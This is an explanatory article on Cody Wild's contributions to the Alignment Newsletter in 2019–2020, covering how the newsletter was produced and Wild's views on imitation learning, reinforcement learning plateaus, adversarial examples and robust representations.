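# Cody Wild's summaries and opinions in the Alignment Newsletter, 2019–2020

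## How the Alignment Newsletter was made and how Cody Wild came to write for it

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of research relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. Rohin Shah started it in 2018 as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and edited it through 173 numbered issues, the last in July 2022. Shah wrote most of it, but other people also wrote for it from September 2018. Cody Wild wrote for it in 2019 and 2020, mostly about machine learning papers.

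Wild and Shah both worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group within the Berkeley AI Research Lab. CHAI's faculty director, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave its objective in *Progress Report* (2023) as turning AI research towards provably beneficial systems. According to Wild's biography on CHAI's *Our People* page, Wild was a research engineer there from 2018 to 2021 and later a research software engineer at Google. Before CHAI, Wild took a master's degree in analytics, worked as a data scientist at LendUp, and then joined an applied research team at Sophos Labs that built deep learning models to detect viruses and other malicious files. The biography also says that, outside work, Wild read technical work in machine learning and published syntheses of it online, which is much what the newsletter needed from its writers. Shah finished the PhD in 2020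 and went on to Google DeepMind.

### From a reading list to a public email

Shah recalled in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) that the idea for the newsletter came from a CHAI seminar, where someone proposed that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to the rest. Shah already had a system for finding papers and offered to do it every time. Since Shah was already writing summaries for private use, it seemed sensible to add a quick summary and a note on who should read each paper. By the fourth internal issue, there were more links than Shah could summarize, and some were sent without summaries.

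This internal run lasted a little under two months. Shah deliberately kept it inside CHAI, believing that people's willingness to try new things is a shared resource and that an unfinished or abandoned newsletter would use some of it up. For the same reason, Shah privately committed to keep going for at least six months, as long as other people found the newsletter valuable. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018, but only to Shah and one test address. The announcement followed, and the second issue had 141 subscribers.

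At first, the summaries were meant to help researchers decide whether to open a paper. Over the first year they got longer, and Shah began to write some of them so that researchers could skip the paper altogether. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) calls the first kind "advertisements" and the second "explanations". An advertisement states the problem and the results, while an explanation also gives the key insight behind the results, unpacks the jargon and adds examples. A short summary that leaves out the method may therefore have served its purpose.

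### The making of an issue

Shah found papers and posts to include through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website for sifting new papers. In April 2019 he complained that Twitter and Arxiv Sanity had become much less useful. Contributors who joined later chose articles that interested them, so the articles each writer covered reflect that person's tastes as well as what was coming out at the time.

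The person who took on the paper, called its summarizer, then filled in a row of a shared Google spreadsheet. One cell held a summary of what the paper or post did and found. Another held a contributor's opinion of it, though some entries had none. Other columns recorded the title, authors, venue, year and category, and whether the entry belonged in the highlights, the opening section for what the editor thought most worth reading. Shah regarded the spreadsheet as the real product, a searchable database of alignment papers, and described the weekly email as its changelog.

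A script turned the new rows into an email. According to the instructions in the published code, CHAI's *recon-email* (2018), the user downloads the spreadsheet as a web page, runs the script, and copies the text out of two browser tabs. One tab contains a private version for a few reviewers, and the other contains the public version, which went to all subscribers through the mailing service Mailchimp. The script stopped with an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or if the summarizer's name was not on its list.

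The next steps were proofreading, fixing typos and updating the database, which together with assembling the issue took Shah about half an hour. The finished issue was also posted on Twitter and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Robert Miles recorded an audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. Nearly all the work was reading and writing. In April 2019 Shah estimated that each issue took 15 to 20 hours in total, of which two other writers contributed between two and five.

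Issue 92 of the Alignment Newsletter contains a typical entry, on a paper by Niels Justesen and colleagues about reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The first line gives the title, the authors and the words "summarized by Zach". According to the summary, agents trained on a single level of a video game tend to fail on new levels. The researchers therefore generated levels automatically and adjusted their difficulty as training went on, and for some games the agents then coped with levels they had not seen. Zach's assessment is in a separate paragraph, labelled "Zach's opinion", which describes the results as "a bit mixed". On two of the games, Zach pointed out, training on one difficult level had worked better than training on many. On a third, Frogs, the new method won 57% of the time, while standard algorithms had made no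 progress after 40 million steps.

The summary and the opinion did not always come from the same person. In the same issue, a contributor named Asya summarized a post by the CHAI researcher Daniel Filan, and the only opinion beneath it is by Shah, who disagrees with a good part of Filan's case. A summary is therefore Wild's if the byline reads "summarized by Cody", and an opinion is Wild's if it is labeled "Cody's opinion".

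Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He believed that many papers are written more to look impressive than to convey facts, and that even honest authors write about ideas they already believe are important. A researcher who had no part in the work can correct for that. Another contributor, Sudhanshu, covered Wild's own research once, in issue 70. The paper, *Adversarial Policies* (2019), studied how one game-playing agent can make another fail by behaving strangely. Adam Gleave led the study, and Wild was one of its six authors.

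### Why Shah wanted more writers

The first two additional writers were Richard Ngo, who volunteered in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks, who joined soon afterwards to cover robustness (how well a model keeps working when its inputs change) and uncertainty. In April 2019, the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* considered paying summarizers, accepting summaries from anyone, and writing a guide for newcomers. Shah preferred to cover a smaller share of the literature because he thought coordinating people and maintaining quality would take too much work.

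Four months later, Shah's view had changed. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, dated 21 August, Shah (2019) reported that the newsletter had a backlog of more than 100 articles and was coming out every other week. There was more to read than before, and Shah had other work that seemed more important and no longer got as much out of reading papers.

Shah gave another reason for bringing in more writers. After more than a year of this work, Shah had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and had become worse at reading other people's posts from their authors' perspective. Shah expected to do worse than before, at least without a lot of effort, on the Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to state an opponent's position so well that nobody can tell it from the real thing. More writers would also give the newsletter a wider range of opinions. On this account, contributors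 such as Wild were there partly to notice things Shah would miss, which makes their opinions worth reading in their own right.

An applicant had to be likely to write at least 20 summaries over time, four of them in the first month. Someone with deep expertise in a neglected topic, such as formal verification, could instead promise to cover the relevant papers for six months. Shah asked for basic familiarity with the arguments about AI safety and a somewhat better grasp of the topic in question. Shah also asked for a sample summary and opinion by 6 September, and expected the sample to take one to four hours. Pay was only a possibility at that stage. Shah also wanted a publisher to take over proofreading and sending the newsletter.

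By 28 September, the newsletter had eight active summarizers, a formal application process and the option of pay for everyone who helped, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Georg Arndt had become the publisher. The notice does not name the summarizers.

### When Wild joined

Wild was almost certainly not yet writing for the newsletter in April 2019. In his retrospective that month, Shah named only Ngo and Hendrycks as additional writers. He also described the script's check on names, which then accepted only "Richard", "Dan H" or a blank cell (meaning Shah), so a row with "Cody" in it would have produced an error.

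Wild's byline had appeared by issue 63, the issue after the one that linked to the call for contributors. Wild's entry in issue 63 covers a paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. Wild wrote only one other entry in the newsletter's adversarial examples category, in issue 68, and Shah added an opinion to both. Most of Wild's writing for the newsletter was on other parts of machine learning, and it continued into 2020.

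It is less clear whether Wild answered the call or was already on the team. In the 2021 retrospective, Shah counts nine other contributors, six of whom joined after the call. Ngo and Hendrycks are two of the three who joined before it, so Wild could be the third or one of the six. One detail weakly suggests the earlier date. Shah asked applicants to choose from a list of six articles for their samples, and to go outside it only if it had nothing in their area. The list included a paper on adversarial examples, but Wild's entry in issue 63 is about a different one. However, a new recruit could easily have written that entry in addition to a sample. Neither retrospective names Wild or gives any contributor's pay or reasons for joining.

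After the expansion, weekly issues resumed and Shah spent less time on them, as intended. Training the new writers also proved easier than expected. Most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries, but by April 2021 more than half of the nine had stopped writing and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah chose not to recruit replacements, having moved towards a newsletter with fewer, longer entries selected according to Shah's own picture of the field. Wild wrote for the newsletter between the expansion and this change, when it had the most writers and Shah was still trying to cover a broad range of work.

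### The policy against strong criticism

When he started the newsletter, Shah decided to avoid strong critiques of any particular piece of research, which affects how to read every opinion in it. He explained his reasons in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*.

Part of the reason was accuracy. Shah found that first criticisms were often too strong or rested on a misunderstanding, and estimated a 90% chance that a bad impression of a paper would improve after a talk with its authors. Shah expected the same for any summarizer, since authors have intuitions about their approach that they don't write down. The figure is a guess, and a friendly conversation can improve an opinion without making it more accurate, but the point about missing context is sound. Shah also didn't want to alienate people, and worried about information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because everyone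 around them seems to hold it. Much of the small field read the newsletter, so an unfair verdict could spread widely.

Shah acknowledged that a writer who holds back some of their beliefs is more likely to say something false by accident or leave a wrong impression, and considered this a real drawback of the policy. The policy also keeps disagreements out of view, and disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress. Shah was less concerned about this because people could still argue on the Alignment Forum, by email, in person, or in the private version of the newsletter, which kept any strong critiques that Shah removed from the public one.

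Shah set the policy before Wild arrived. In a September 2019 notice, CHAI mentioned standardized "norms and standards" for the enlarged team but did not spell them out, so the rule likely, though not certainly, applied to contributors as well as the editor. If it did, the absence of harsh words from Wild's published opinions is poor evidence that Wild liked a paper. Zach's entry shows that milder reservations were allowed. These deserve more weight than their tone suggests, because a polite doubt, though it may be all that Wild thought, may also be the publishable part of a stronger objection.

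## Wild's summaries and opinions on reinforcement learning and imitation learning

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase its total reward. *Alignment and RL for LLMs* (Gulcehre and Cevher, 2025) presents this as a general framework for describing how agents learn to solve problems. In imitation learning, the agent gets no reward and instead trains to copy the recorded behavior of a demonstrator, usually a person. Stanford HAI's *Training Smarter Bots for the Real World* (2022) gives the example of a 2021 contest in the video game Minecraft, whose organizers required agents to learn tasks, such as finding a cave, from human demonstrations without rewards.

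Wild wrote at least eight entries on these subjects, in issues 58, 60 and 65, and five of them are about using demonstrations. Wild was already on the team when Shah called for contributors, since issue 60 contains a job notice with a deadline of 16 August, five days before the call.

### Small errors that compound

Behavioral cloning, the most direct form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in a given state. In issue 60, Wild covered *SQIL*, a paper by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues that tries to fix a weakness of this method. A cloned agent has trained only on states that the expert visited. A mistake can put it in an unfamiliar state, where its predictions are worse and it is more likely to make another mistake.

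Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step task. On average, it will be off course for one step if it always recovers immediately, but for about 37 if it never recovers, because the chance that it has gone wrong rises from 1% at the first step to 63% at the last.

Reddy and colleagues had the agent learn a Q function, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. The agent still learns to copy the expert, but training also penalizes temporal-difference error, the gap between the Q function's estimate before an action and the sum of the reward received and the estimate afterwards. If the estimate is 10 before an action that earns nothing and 6 after it, the error is 4 (ignoring any discount for delay).

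Copying alone leaves much of the Q function undetermined. An agent that turns its estimates into probabilities with the common softmax formula will choose the first of two actions 88% of the time whether the estimates are 2 and 0 or 12 and 10, so demonstrations can't show how one state compares with another. The penalty ties the estimates in each state to those in the states that follow. Wild explained that the hope is for this effect to spread outward and pull the agent back towards states where its predictions are more confident.

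Wild's summary includes no experimental results, so readers can't judge from it how well the repair works. In the opinion, Wild called the idea clever and relatively clean but thought behavioral cloning "too brittle of a conceptual frame" for building really robust imitators. Wild also wondered whether the same penalty could make exploration safer in other off-policy methods, in which an agent learns from actions its current policy did not choose.

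The MineRL competition partly tests the charge that imitation learning is brittle. According to Shah's summary in issue 94 of the Alignment Newsletter, teams had to train an agent to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, using limited computing power, practice and human demonstrations. None succeeded. The second-place team used pure imitation and scored 42.41 points, while the eighth-place team used pure reinforcement learning and scored 8.25. Imitation was clearly useful when practice was scarce, though a score in one game doesn't measure the robustness Wild had in mind. The third-place team cloned human players and then improved the clone by reinforcement learning, which is a sensible approach for anyone who, like Wild, doubts that cloning is enough by itself.

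### A demonstrator with two habits

Imitation is also difficult when the expert has more than one good way of doing something. In issue 58, Wild summarized *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, in which Liyiming Ke and colleagues treated imitation as matching the imitator's distribution of behavior to the expert's. An f-divergence, Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)), measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q, and different choices of the function f give different measures. One of them is the KL divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which is not symmetric, so it matters whether p is the expert's distribution or the imitator's.

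For example, an expert driver who meets a tree in the road might steer left or right equally often and go straight only once in a thousand times. One imitator steers left 98% of the time, and steers right and goes straight 1% of the time each. A second imitator does all three equally often. With the expert first, the KL divergence is 1.61 for the first imitator and 0.40 for the second, so training would favor the second, which hits the tree a third of the time. With the imitator first (the "reverse" KL), the figures are 0.64 and 1.67, so training would favor the first.

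Wild explained the safety argument in similar terms, saying that the average of two safe behaviors may not be safe. Ke and colleagues argued that existing methods implicitly use divergence measures that push the imitator to cover everything the expert does. They built an imitator that instead minimizes an approximation of the reverse KL divergence.

Wild liked how the paper connected ideas from two areas, but expected the method to make it even harder for an imitator to outperform its demonstrator. Wild added that this was more a criticism of imitation learning in general. The general criticism is sound, since an imitator that matches its demonstrator perfectly does no better. It is less clear that the reverse KL makes the problem worse. The choice of measure matters when the imitator can't match the demonstrator exactly, and the reverse KL then encourages it to drop some of the demonstrator's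 habits. An imitator that dropped a bad habit would outperform its demonstrator, although nothing in the method makes it keep the better habits.

The same ceiling on performance may make imitation learning safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explained why they think each is mistaken. Their conclusion would not automatically extend to a system that began as an imitator and then kept learning in order to surpass its demonstrators.

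### Getting past the demonstrator

Wild returned to this ceiling in issue 60, with a paper by Daniel Brown and colleagues called *Ranking-Based Reward Extrapolation without Rankings*. The team's earlier method, T-REX, started from several recordings of behavior that people had ranked from worse to better. It learned a reward function that agreed with the ranking, and because the function could extend beyond the best recording, an agent trained on it could outperform the demonstrator. The new method, D-REX, removes the need for human rankings:

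1. Clone the demonstrator, who may be far from perfect.
2. Make the clone gradually worse by adding more and more random noise to its actions.
3. Rank the resulting behavior by assuming that more noise means less reward.
4. Give that ranking to T-REX.

Wild called D-REX's approach "potentially a straightforward and clever trick" and asked how much it loses compared with T-REX, which has real rankings, and why noise should reveal anything about the underlying reward. Wild did not think the assumption was obviously false, but wanted more justification for it.

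The second question concerns the method's central assumption, that adding more noise to the clone makes it perform worse. This is reasonable at the extremes, because enough noise makes any policy random, so if the clone is better than random, the noisiest version must be worse than the original. The versions in between may not follow that order, and a little noise might even improve a clone of a demonstrator who mostly stands still. Even a correct order does not guarantee a useful reward function, since one that merely penalized jerky movement could produce the same ranking. Wild reports that Brown and colleagues matched T-REX's ability to beat the demonstrator, but gives no scores and does not name the tasks.

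### Learning from play

Wild was more enthusiastic about *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, a robotics paper in issue 65. Shah put the entry in the highlights and named the issue after it. The usual way to teach a robot by imitation is to collect demonstrations of each task separately, which becomes laborious as the number of tasks grows. Random movement is easy to collect, but it rarely includes anything like putting a block in a drawer. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) instead recorded people playing with objects through a remote-controlled robot. Nobody had to divide the recording into tasks, label it or reset the scene. In the same collection time, play covered about four times as much of the space of possible interactions as task demonstrations did.

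Training starts by cutting short windows out of the recording and treating the last state in each window as a goal the person was trying to reach. According to *Transfer learning from play and language*, a developer's notes on rebuilding the method, a few hours of play yield millions of overlapping windows. For example, three hours recorded at ten steps a second is 108,000 steps, and taking every window between 10 and 40 steps long gives about 3.3 million windows.

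There are usually many ways to get from the first state to the last, so a network that predicted one average route would have the same problem as the driver and the tree. Lynch and colleagues dealt with this by having the system represent each route as a vector, which they called a plan. Three parts of the system learn together:

- An encoder sees everything that happened in the window and produces a distribution over plans.
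- A second network sees only the first and last states and predicts its own distribution over plans.
- A decoder takes a plan, the current state and the goal, and outputs the next action.

Training rewards the decoder for reproducing the person's actions and uses a KL divergence to bring the two distributions of plans together. The KL term makes the system usable later, when the encoder has no completed window to process. The robot then has only its present state and a goal, so it takes a plan from the second network and uses the decoder to carry it out.

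Wild explains this mechanism in detail and reports that the single play-trained model outperformed models trained separately on demonstrations of each task, but doesn't say by how much. Wild "really liked this paper", calling it creative in how it combines ideas and pragmatic about the problem of getting human data.

Later work supports the judgement that the approach was practical. In issue 103, another contributor, Robert, described a follow-up also led by Lynch. People watched short clips of play and wrote an instruction that each clip fulfilled. With a small number of these labels and a large amount of unlabeled play, a robot learned to follow long sequences of written instructions and outperformed the original method, which needed a picture of the goal. The evidence would be stronger if it came from a different group.

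Play removes the need for labeling but still requires a person to control the robot. According to the *Mirror Learning* page of PLAI, a research group at the University of British Columbia, modern imitation systems still depend heavily on first-person demonstrations collected by remote or direct control. To address this, the group uses video-generating models to turn footage of someone else doing a task into footage from the learner's own viewpoint.

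### Demonstrations as a guide to exploration

Demonstrations can also help an agent that does have a reward. In many tasks, the agent gets no reward until it has completed a long series of steps, and until then it has nothing to learn from. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts.

In issue 65 of the Alignment Newsletter, Wild summarized a paper on this problem by Caglar Gulcehre, Tom Le Paine and colleagues. Their system, R2D3, uses about 100 demonstrations. It keeps the demonstrators' experience and the agent's own in separate pools and trains on samples from both, favoring the steps in each pool with the highest temporal-difference error. Its Q function includes a recurrent network, which acts as a memory when the agent can't see everything relevant at once. R2D3 reached human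 level on four of eight difficult tasks, while the comparison methods almost never succeeded on any of the eight.

Wild noted that the technique was a fairly simple merger of existing ones but still found the results "surprisingly impressive". The tasks needed long chains of correct actions, which are hard to discover without demonstrations. They also varied a lot from one attempt to the next, which makes pure imitation difficult. This is a good explanation of why a combination should help, and it fits Wild's earlier worry about cloned agents in unfamiliar states. However, Wild does not name the competing methods or discuss the four tasks on which R2D3 fell short. A combination is also not always the best choice. In the MineRL competition, the team that combined cloning with reinforcement learning finished one place behind the team that used imitation alone.

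### Why agents stop improving

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, tried to explain why reinforcement learning agents often stop improving for long stretches of training and then start again. In issue 58, Wild described two conditions behind these plateaus. First, the task contains several sub-tasks that depend on the same network parameters, so an update that improves the agent at one can make it worse at another. Second, how fast the agent learns a sub-task depends on how good it already is at it. This happens because many agents learn on-policy, from the actions their current policy chooses. An agent that rarely reaches some part of a task collects little data there, so it has little chance to improve.

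A toy calculation shows how the two conditions work together. In it, an agent succeeds at sub-task A 50% of the time and at sub-task B 2% of the time. Without interference, its success rate x on a sub-task would rise by x(1 − x) in each round of training. This gain is small when x is near 0, because the agent has few successes to learn from, and when x is near 1, because it has little left to learn. With interference, the success rate on each sub-task also falls by a tenth of the other's x(1 − x).

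| Round | A | B | Average of A and B | B without interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 26% | 2% |
| 2 | 94% | 1% | 47% | 8% |
| 4 | 100% | 3% | 51% | 28% |
| 6 | 99% | 10% | 55% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 36% | 67% | 99% |

In the first round, B should gain about 2 percentage points, but A's progress lowers it by 2.5, so B gets slightly worse. It begins to recover only when A has almost nothing left to learn. The average barely moves between rounds 4 and 6, although half the task is still unlearned. Schaul and colleagues described the same pattern, in which the agent passes through a series of plateaus and in effect learns one thing at a time.

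Wild thought this was a "useful mental concept" but a hard problem to fix. The only remedy Wild saw was to prefer off-policy methods, since researchers can't split a real task into separate components as Schaul and colleagues did in their toy example.

Off-policy learning helps with the second condition. If demonstrations supplied data on B at a steady rate, so that the gain on B were 0.25(1 − x), B would rise from 2% to 24% in the first round. But off-policy learning doesn't help with the first condition, because updates for one sub-task could still damage the other.

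*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), which Shah summarized in issue 91 of the Alignment Newsletter, soon gave a partial counterexample to Wild's claim about splitting tasks. The paper tested whether this kind of interference slows learning in video games. The researchers trained an agent until its reward stopped rising, then trained a new network starting from the states that the first agent had reached, and ran the two in sequence. They called the new network the Memento agent, after the film about a man who can't form new memories, because it has no knowledge of what came before.

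The Memento agent reliably made further progress in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of different steps, but not in *Pong*, where play stays much the same throughout. Doubling the original agent's training and network size did not help nearly as much. Wild was right that nobody can neatly list the sub-tasks of a real game, but Fedus and colleagues did not need such a list, at least for games that unfold in stages, because they divided the task at the point where the original agent's progress plateaued.

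It is uncertain how far the problem extends beyond such games. Shah considered the Atari results pretty strong evidence of interference, but noted that OpenAI Five, which played the strategy game *Dota 2*, had trained well despite the game's many sub-tasks. He thought the most plausible explanation was that skills in *Dota* overlap more, so learning one does less harm to the others. In the toy calculation, that harm would be well below a tenth.

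### Influence and language

Wild's two remaining entries on reinforcement learning are both in issue 58:

- *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep RL*, by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. The researchers gave some agents extra reward for influencing what other agents did. Even a few of these influencers helped groups to coordinate and earn more in total. Wild was interested that apparently altruistic behavior could come from rewarding influence instead of help, but wanted a less lopsided version, because the influencers formed a separate group that gave up some ordinary reward. The concern is justified. Almost any bonus that draws some agents away from competing for a shared resource could benefit the group, so success in a few environments is weak evidence that influence leads to cooperation in general.
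- *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, by Jelena Luketina and colleagues. They urged researchers to use language models already trained on large collections of text, and to test agents on language written by people. Wild found the survey solid and a useful starting point, though not deep on any one technique. The recommendation held up well: in the follow-up to the play paper, Lynch's team improved their robot's performance by using a pretrained language model to interpret instructions.

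## Wild's summaries and opinions on representation learning and robustness

The language model that improved Lynch's robot had already learned from large amounts of text to turn sentences into features. This is an example of representation learning, which trains a network to turn raw input, such as images, into features useful for later tasks. An input's representation is the list of numbers that describes its features. Image classifiers also build representations. Most of a classifier's layers turn pixels into features, and the last layer turns the features into a label.

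Representation learning and robustness meet in the study of adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that Wild wrote about in issues 63 and 68.

### Defenses that cover one kind of attack

A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Random noise that moves every number up or down by 0.03 typically changes the total by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each 0.03 change so that they all push the total the same way, which moves it by 0.92. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can find harmful changes with the same calculus that programmers use to train them.

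The usual defense is adversarial training. For each training image x with correct label y, an attack searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on x + δ, still labeled y. A change is usually permitted if its size, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), stays below a limit ε. Researchers call the set of such changes an L-p norm ball. When p is 2, the size is ordinary distance, and as p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest change to any single number in the image.

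In issue 63 of the Alignment Newsletter, Wild covered *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, in which Daniel Kang and colleagues asked whether adversarial training against one type of attack also protects a network against other types. Training against attacks based on one L-p norm worked reasonably well against attacks based on others. It did little against attacks that used artificial snow, JPEG compression or a patterned texture called Gabor noise, and sometimes left the network more vulnerable to them.

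Such comparisons need care because ε means different things for different attacks. In the example above, moving every number by 0.03 is a change of size 0.03 if p is infinite and about 1.7 if p is 2. Kang and colleagues therefore matched the attacks by how much each one lowered a network's accuracy and published a table of the matching sizes.

Wild did not find the result "hugely surprising", because the past "whack-a-mole" between attack and defense suggested that each defense was narrow. Wild still valued the paper's new attacks, its calibration and the prominence it gave the problem. Wild's lack of surprise was reasonable, since Matt Jordan and colleagues had already found that robustness to some kinds of change does not carry over to others. Dan Hendrycks had summarized their paper in issue 48.

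In an added opinion, Shah read the paper Wild summarized as a call to stop concentrating on L-p norms, in line with a recent article by Justin Gilmer and Hendrycks. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Hendrycks was also one of the paper's five authors.

Later entries mostly support Wild's view of adversarial training. In issue 64, Flo Dorner described a collection of unaltered photographs, also assembled by Hendrycks and colleagues, on which popular classifiers were right only about 5% of the time. Adversarial training helped little, but changes to the network's architecture raised accuracy to about 15%.

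In issue 92 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarized work by Ian Fischer and colleagues, who penalized a network for keeping more information about an image than it needed to predict the label. Their networks became somewhat robust to several kinds of attack without training on any of them and without losing accuracy. Wild's pessimism therefore applies better to defenses that train against a particular attack than to defenses in general.

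### Features that people can't see

Wild's entry in issue 68 builds on a paper that Shah had covered in the highlights of issue 62. The paper examined whether a network misclassifies an adversarial example because it has learned something false or because it has learned something true that people don't notice.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

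1. Take a training picture, for example of a dog.
2. Alter it imperceptibly until an existing classifier labels it a cat.
3. Change its label to "cat".
4. Treat the whole collection this way by a fixed rule, so that every dog becomes a cat, every cat becomes a bird, and so on.
5. Train a new classifier on the result and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. A classifier that learned perfectly from the visible content would call every dog in the test a cat and score 0%, while one that guessed would score 10%. The new classifier scored 44%. Only the imperceptible changes linked the training pictures to their new labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats and help identify them. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features because they are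 useful for classification but easy for an attacker to alter.

In a second experiment, the team took the opposite approach and used an adversarially trained classifier to make pictures containing only the features it relied on. Other networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way were also robust, which suggests that much of the weakness to adversarial examples comes from the data.

The online journal *Distill* published several responses, which Shah summarized alongside the paper. Gabriel Goh checked whether the altered pictures contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the new class. He found some when the new labels were random, but few when they followed a fixed rule. This makes sense, because under a fixed rule the visible content consistently points to a wrong answer. These traces therefore can't easily explain the 44%.

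Eric Wallace saw the experiment as distillation, in which one model learns to copy another. He trained a model to recognize handwritten digits, kept only the pictures it got wrong, and trained a second model on those pictures, labeled with the first model's wrong answers. The second model still did fairly well on ordinary digits. Shah accepted the comparison but didn't think it weakened the paper's case, since the first model's mistakes could be passing non-robust features on to the second.

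Nakkiran (2019) raised the objection that most limits the paper's scope in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made adversarial examples that fooled one classifier but did not transfer to others. When he repeated the relabeling experiment with them, the new classifier did badly on ordinary pictures, so the adversarial changes contained nothing generally useful. He also built a dataset in which every useful feature was robust, and an ordinary network trained on it was still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

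Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out bugs. Their thesis was that fixing the bugs would not make adversarial examples disappear. This claim is narrower than their original paper's title suggests, but the evidence supports it. Nakkiran's result even supports their thesis, because it implies that the many adversarial examples that do transfer between models have something real in common.

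Whether people can perceive the features is less settled. Some researchers have since argued that adversarial changes mislead the network mainly through patterns that people can recognize. If so, networks may differ from people more in how faint a signal they respond to than in which patterns they use.

### Whether robust networks see as people do

Engstrom, Ilyas and the rest of the same group next asked whether a network that ignores imperceptible features learns a more human-like representation. Wild summarized their paper, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, in issue 68.

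The test starts with two pictures, such as a dog and a ship. The researchers repeatedly adjust the pixels of the dog picture until the network's representation of it matches that of the ship. If the network represents pictures as people do, the result should look like the ship. It did with adversarially trained classifiers, but with ordinary classifiers it still looked like the dog, which means that two pictures a person could easily tell apart had nearly the same representation.

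Wild reported a second piece of evidence from feature visualization, in which researchers generate a picture that strongly activates one feature. On ordinary networks, this produces noise unless they add constraints that favor natural-looking pictures. The robust networks produced meaningful pictures without those constraints.

Wild found the paper clear and well written, and was particularly interested in the subject. Wild had thought for some time that models vulnerable to adversarial attack "aren't wrong in some absolute sense", only relative to human perception. Buckner later reviewed the research in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* and reached a compatible view, that networks may be detecting features that are useful for prediction but inscrutable to people.

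A monkey experiment that Shah summarized in issue 138 also fits Wild's position. Li Yuan and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' brains, then used it to alter pictures of faces so that monkeys confused monkey faces with human ones. People who saw the pictures for about a second also made mistakes reasonably often. Pictures designed to fool an ordinary face classifier did not fool the monkeys. Whether a picture is an adversarial example therefore depends partly on the viewer, although Shah pointed out that these alterations were large enough to see.

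Even so, some of the mistakes would count as mistakes by any standard. Nakkiran's examples exploit quirks of a single model that don't help it with anything. In the article that Shah mentioned, Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that networks rely on correlations that hold in the test pictures but break when conditions change. For example, a classifier trained to resist L-p attacks can become worse at recognizing objects in fog. A driver could reasonably call that a failure without appealing to how people see. Wild's claim is sound for features that stay useful wherever the model will operate, but doubtful for other features.

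Shah agreed with Wild but added a distinction. Adversarial training makes sure that a small change in pixels causes only a small change in the representation. The dog-and-ship test found the reverse, that pictures with similar representations also look similar. This was a real discovery, because nothing guarantees it. For example, a representation that recorded only average brightness would change very little after a small change in pixels, but a dog and a ship could have the same average.

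Shah was less convinced that the features had human meanings. According to the paper, adding a "stripes" feature to a picture of an animal put stripes on the animal but not on the background. When Shah tried the interactive version, much of the background seemed to get stripes too. Wild's opinion does not address this question. Given the evidence in the entry, the safest reading of "human-like" is that it describes which pictures the network treats as similar.

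### Learning features without labels

The classifiers in these experiments learned their features from labeled pictures. Labels are expensive, so many methods instead train a network on a task built from unlabeled data. One common approach is contrastive learning, in which the network must pick the true match for an input from a set of decoys. The true match might be an altered copy of the same picture or the next frame of the same video. The decoys come from other pictures or videos.

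Suppose there are four candidates, one true match and three decoys. The network turns the input and every candidate into representations and scores how well each candidate fits the input. If the true match scores 3 and the decoys score 1, 0 and 0, the softmax formula gives the true match a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹ + 1 + 1), or 81%. Training raises the logarithm of this probability, which pulls the representations of matching items together and pushes the others apart.

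Shah explained in issue 92 of the Alignment Newsletter why this encourages useful features. A network that had to redraw a whole scene would need to store the color of a wall that never changes. A contrastive network doesn't need to store it, because the color appears in every candidate and can't help pick out the right one. So the features depend heavily on the choice of decoys. The number of decoys also matters. The objective sets a lower bound on the information that the representation shares with its match, but with K candidates this bound can't exceed log K, which is about 1.4 for four candidates and 6.9 for a thousand.

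A network can also learn a representation of a task. In issue 63, Wild covered a paper by Kate Rakelly, Aurick Zhou and colleagues on meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practices many tasks to learn a new one quickly. Their agent describes each task with a vector. It starts with a broad distribution over possible vectors, draws one as a guess, acts on it, and narrows the distribution as it gains experience. In a simple case where the initial variance and the noise variance of each observation are both 1, four observations reduce the variance to 0.2.

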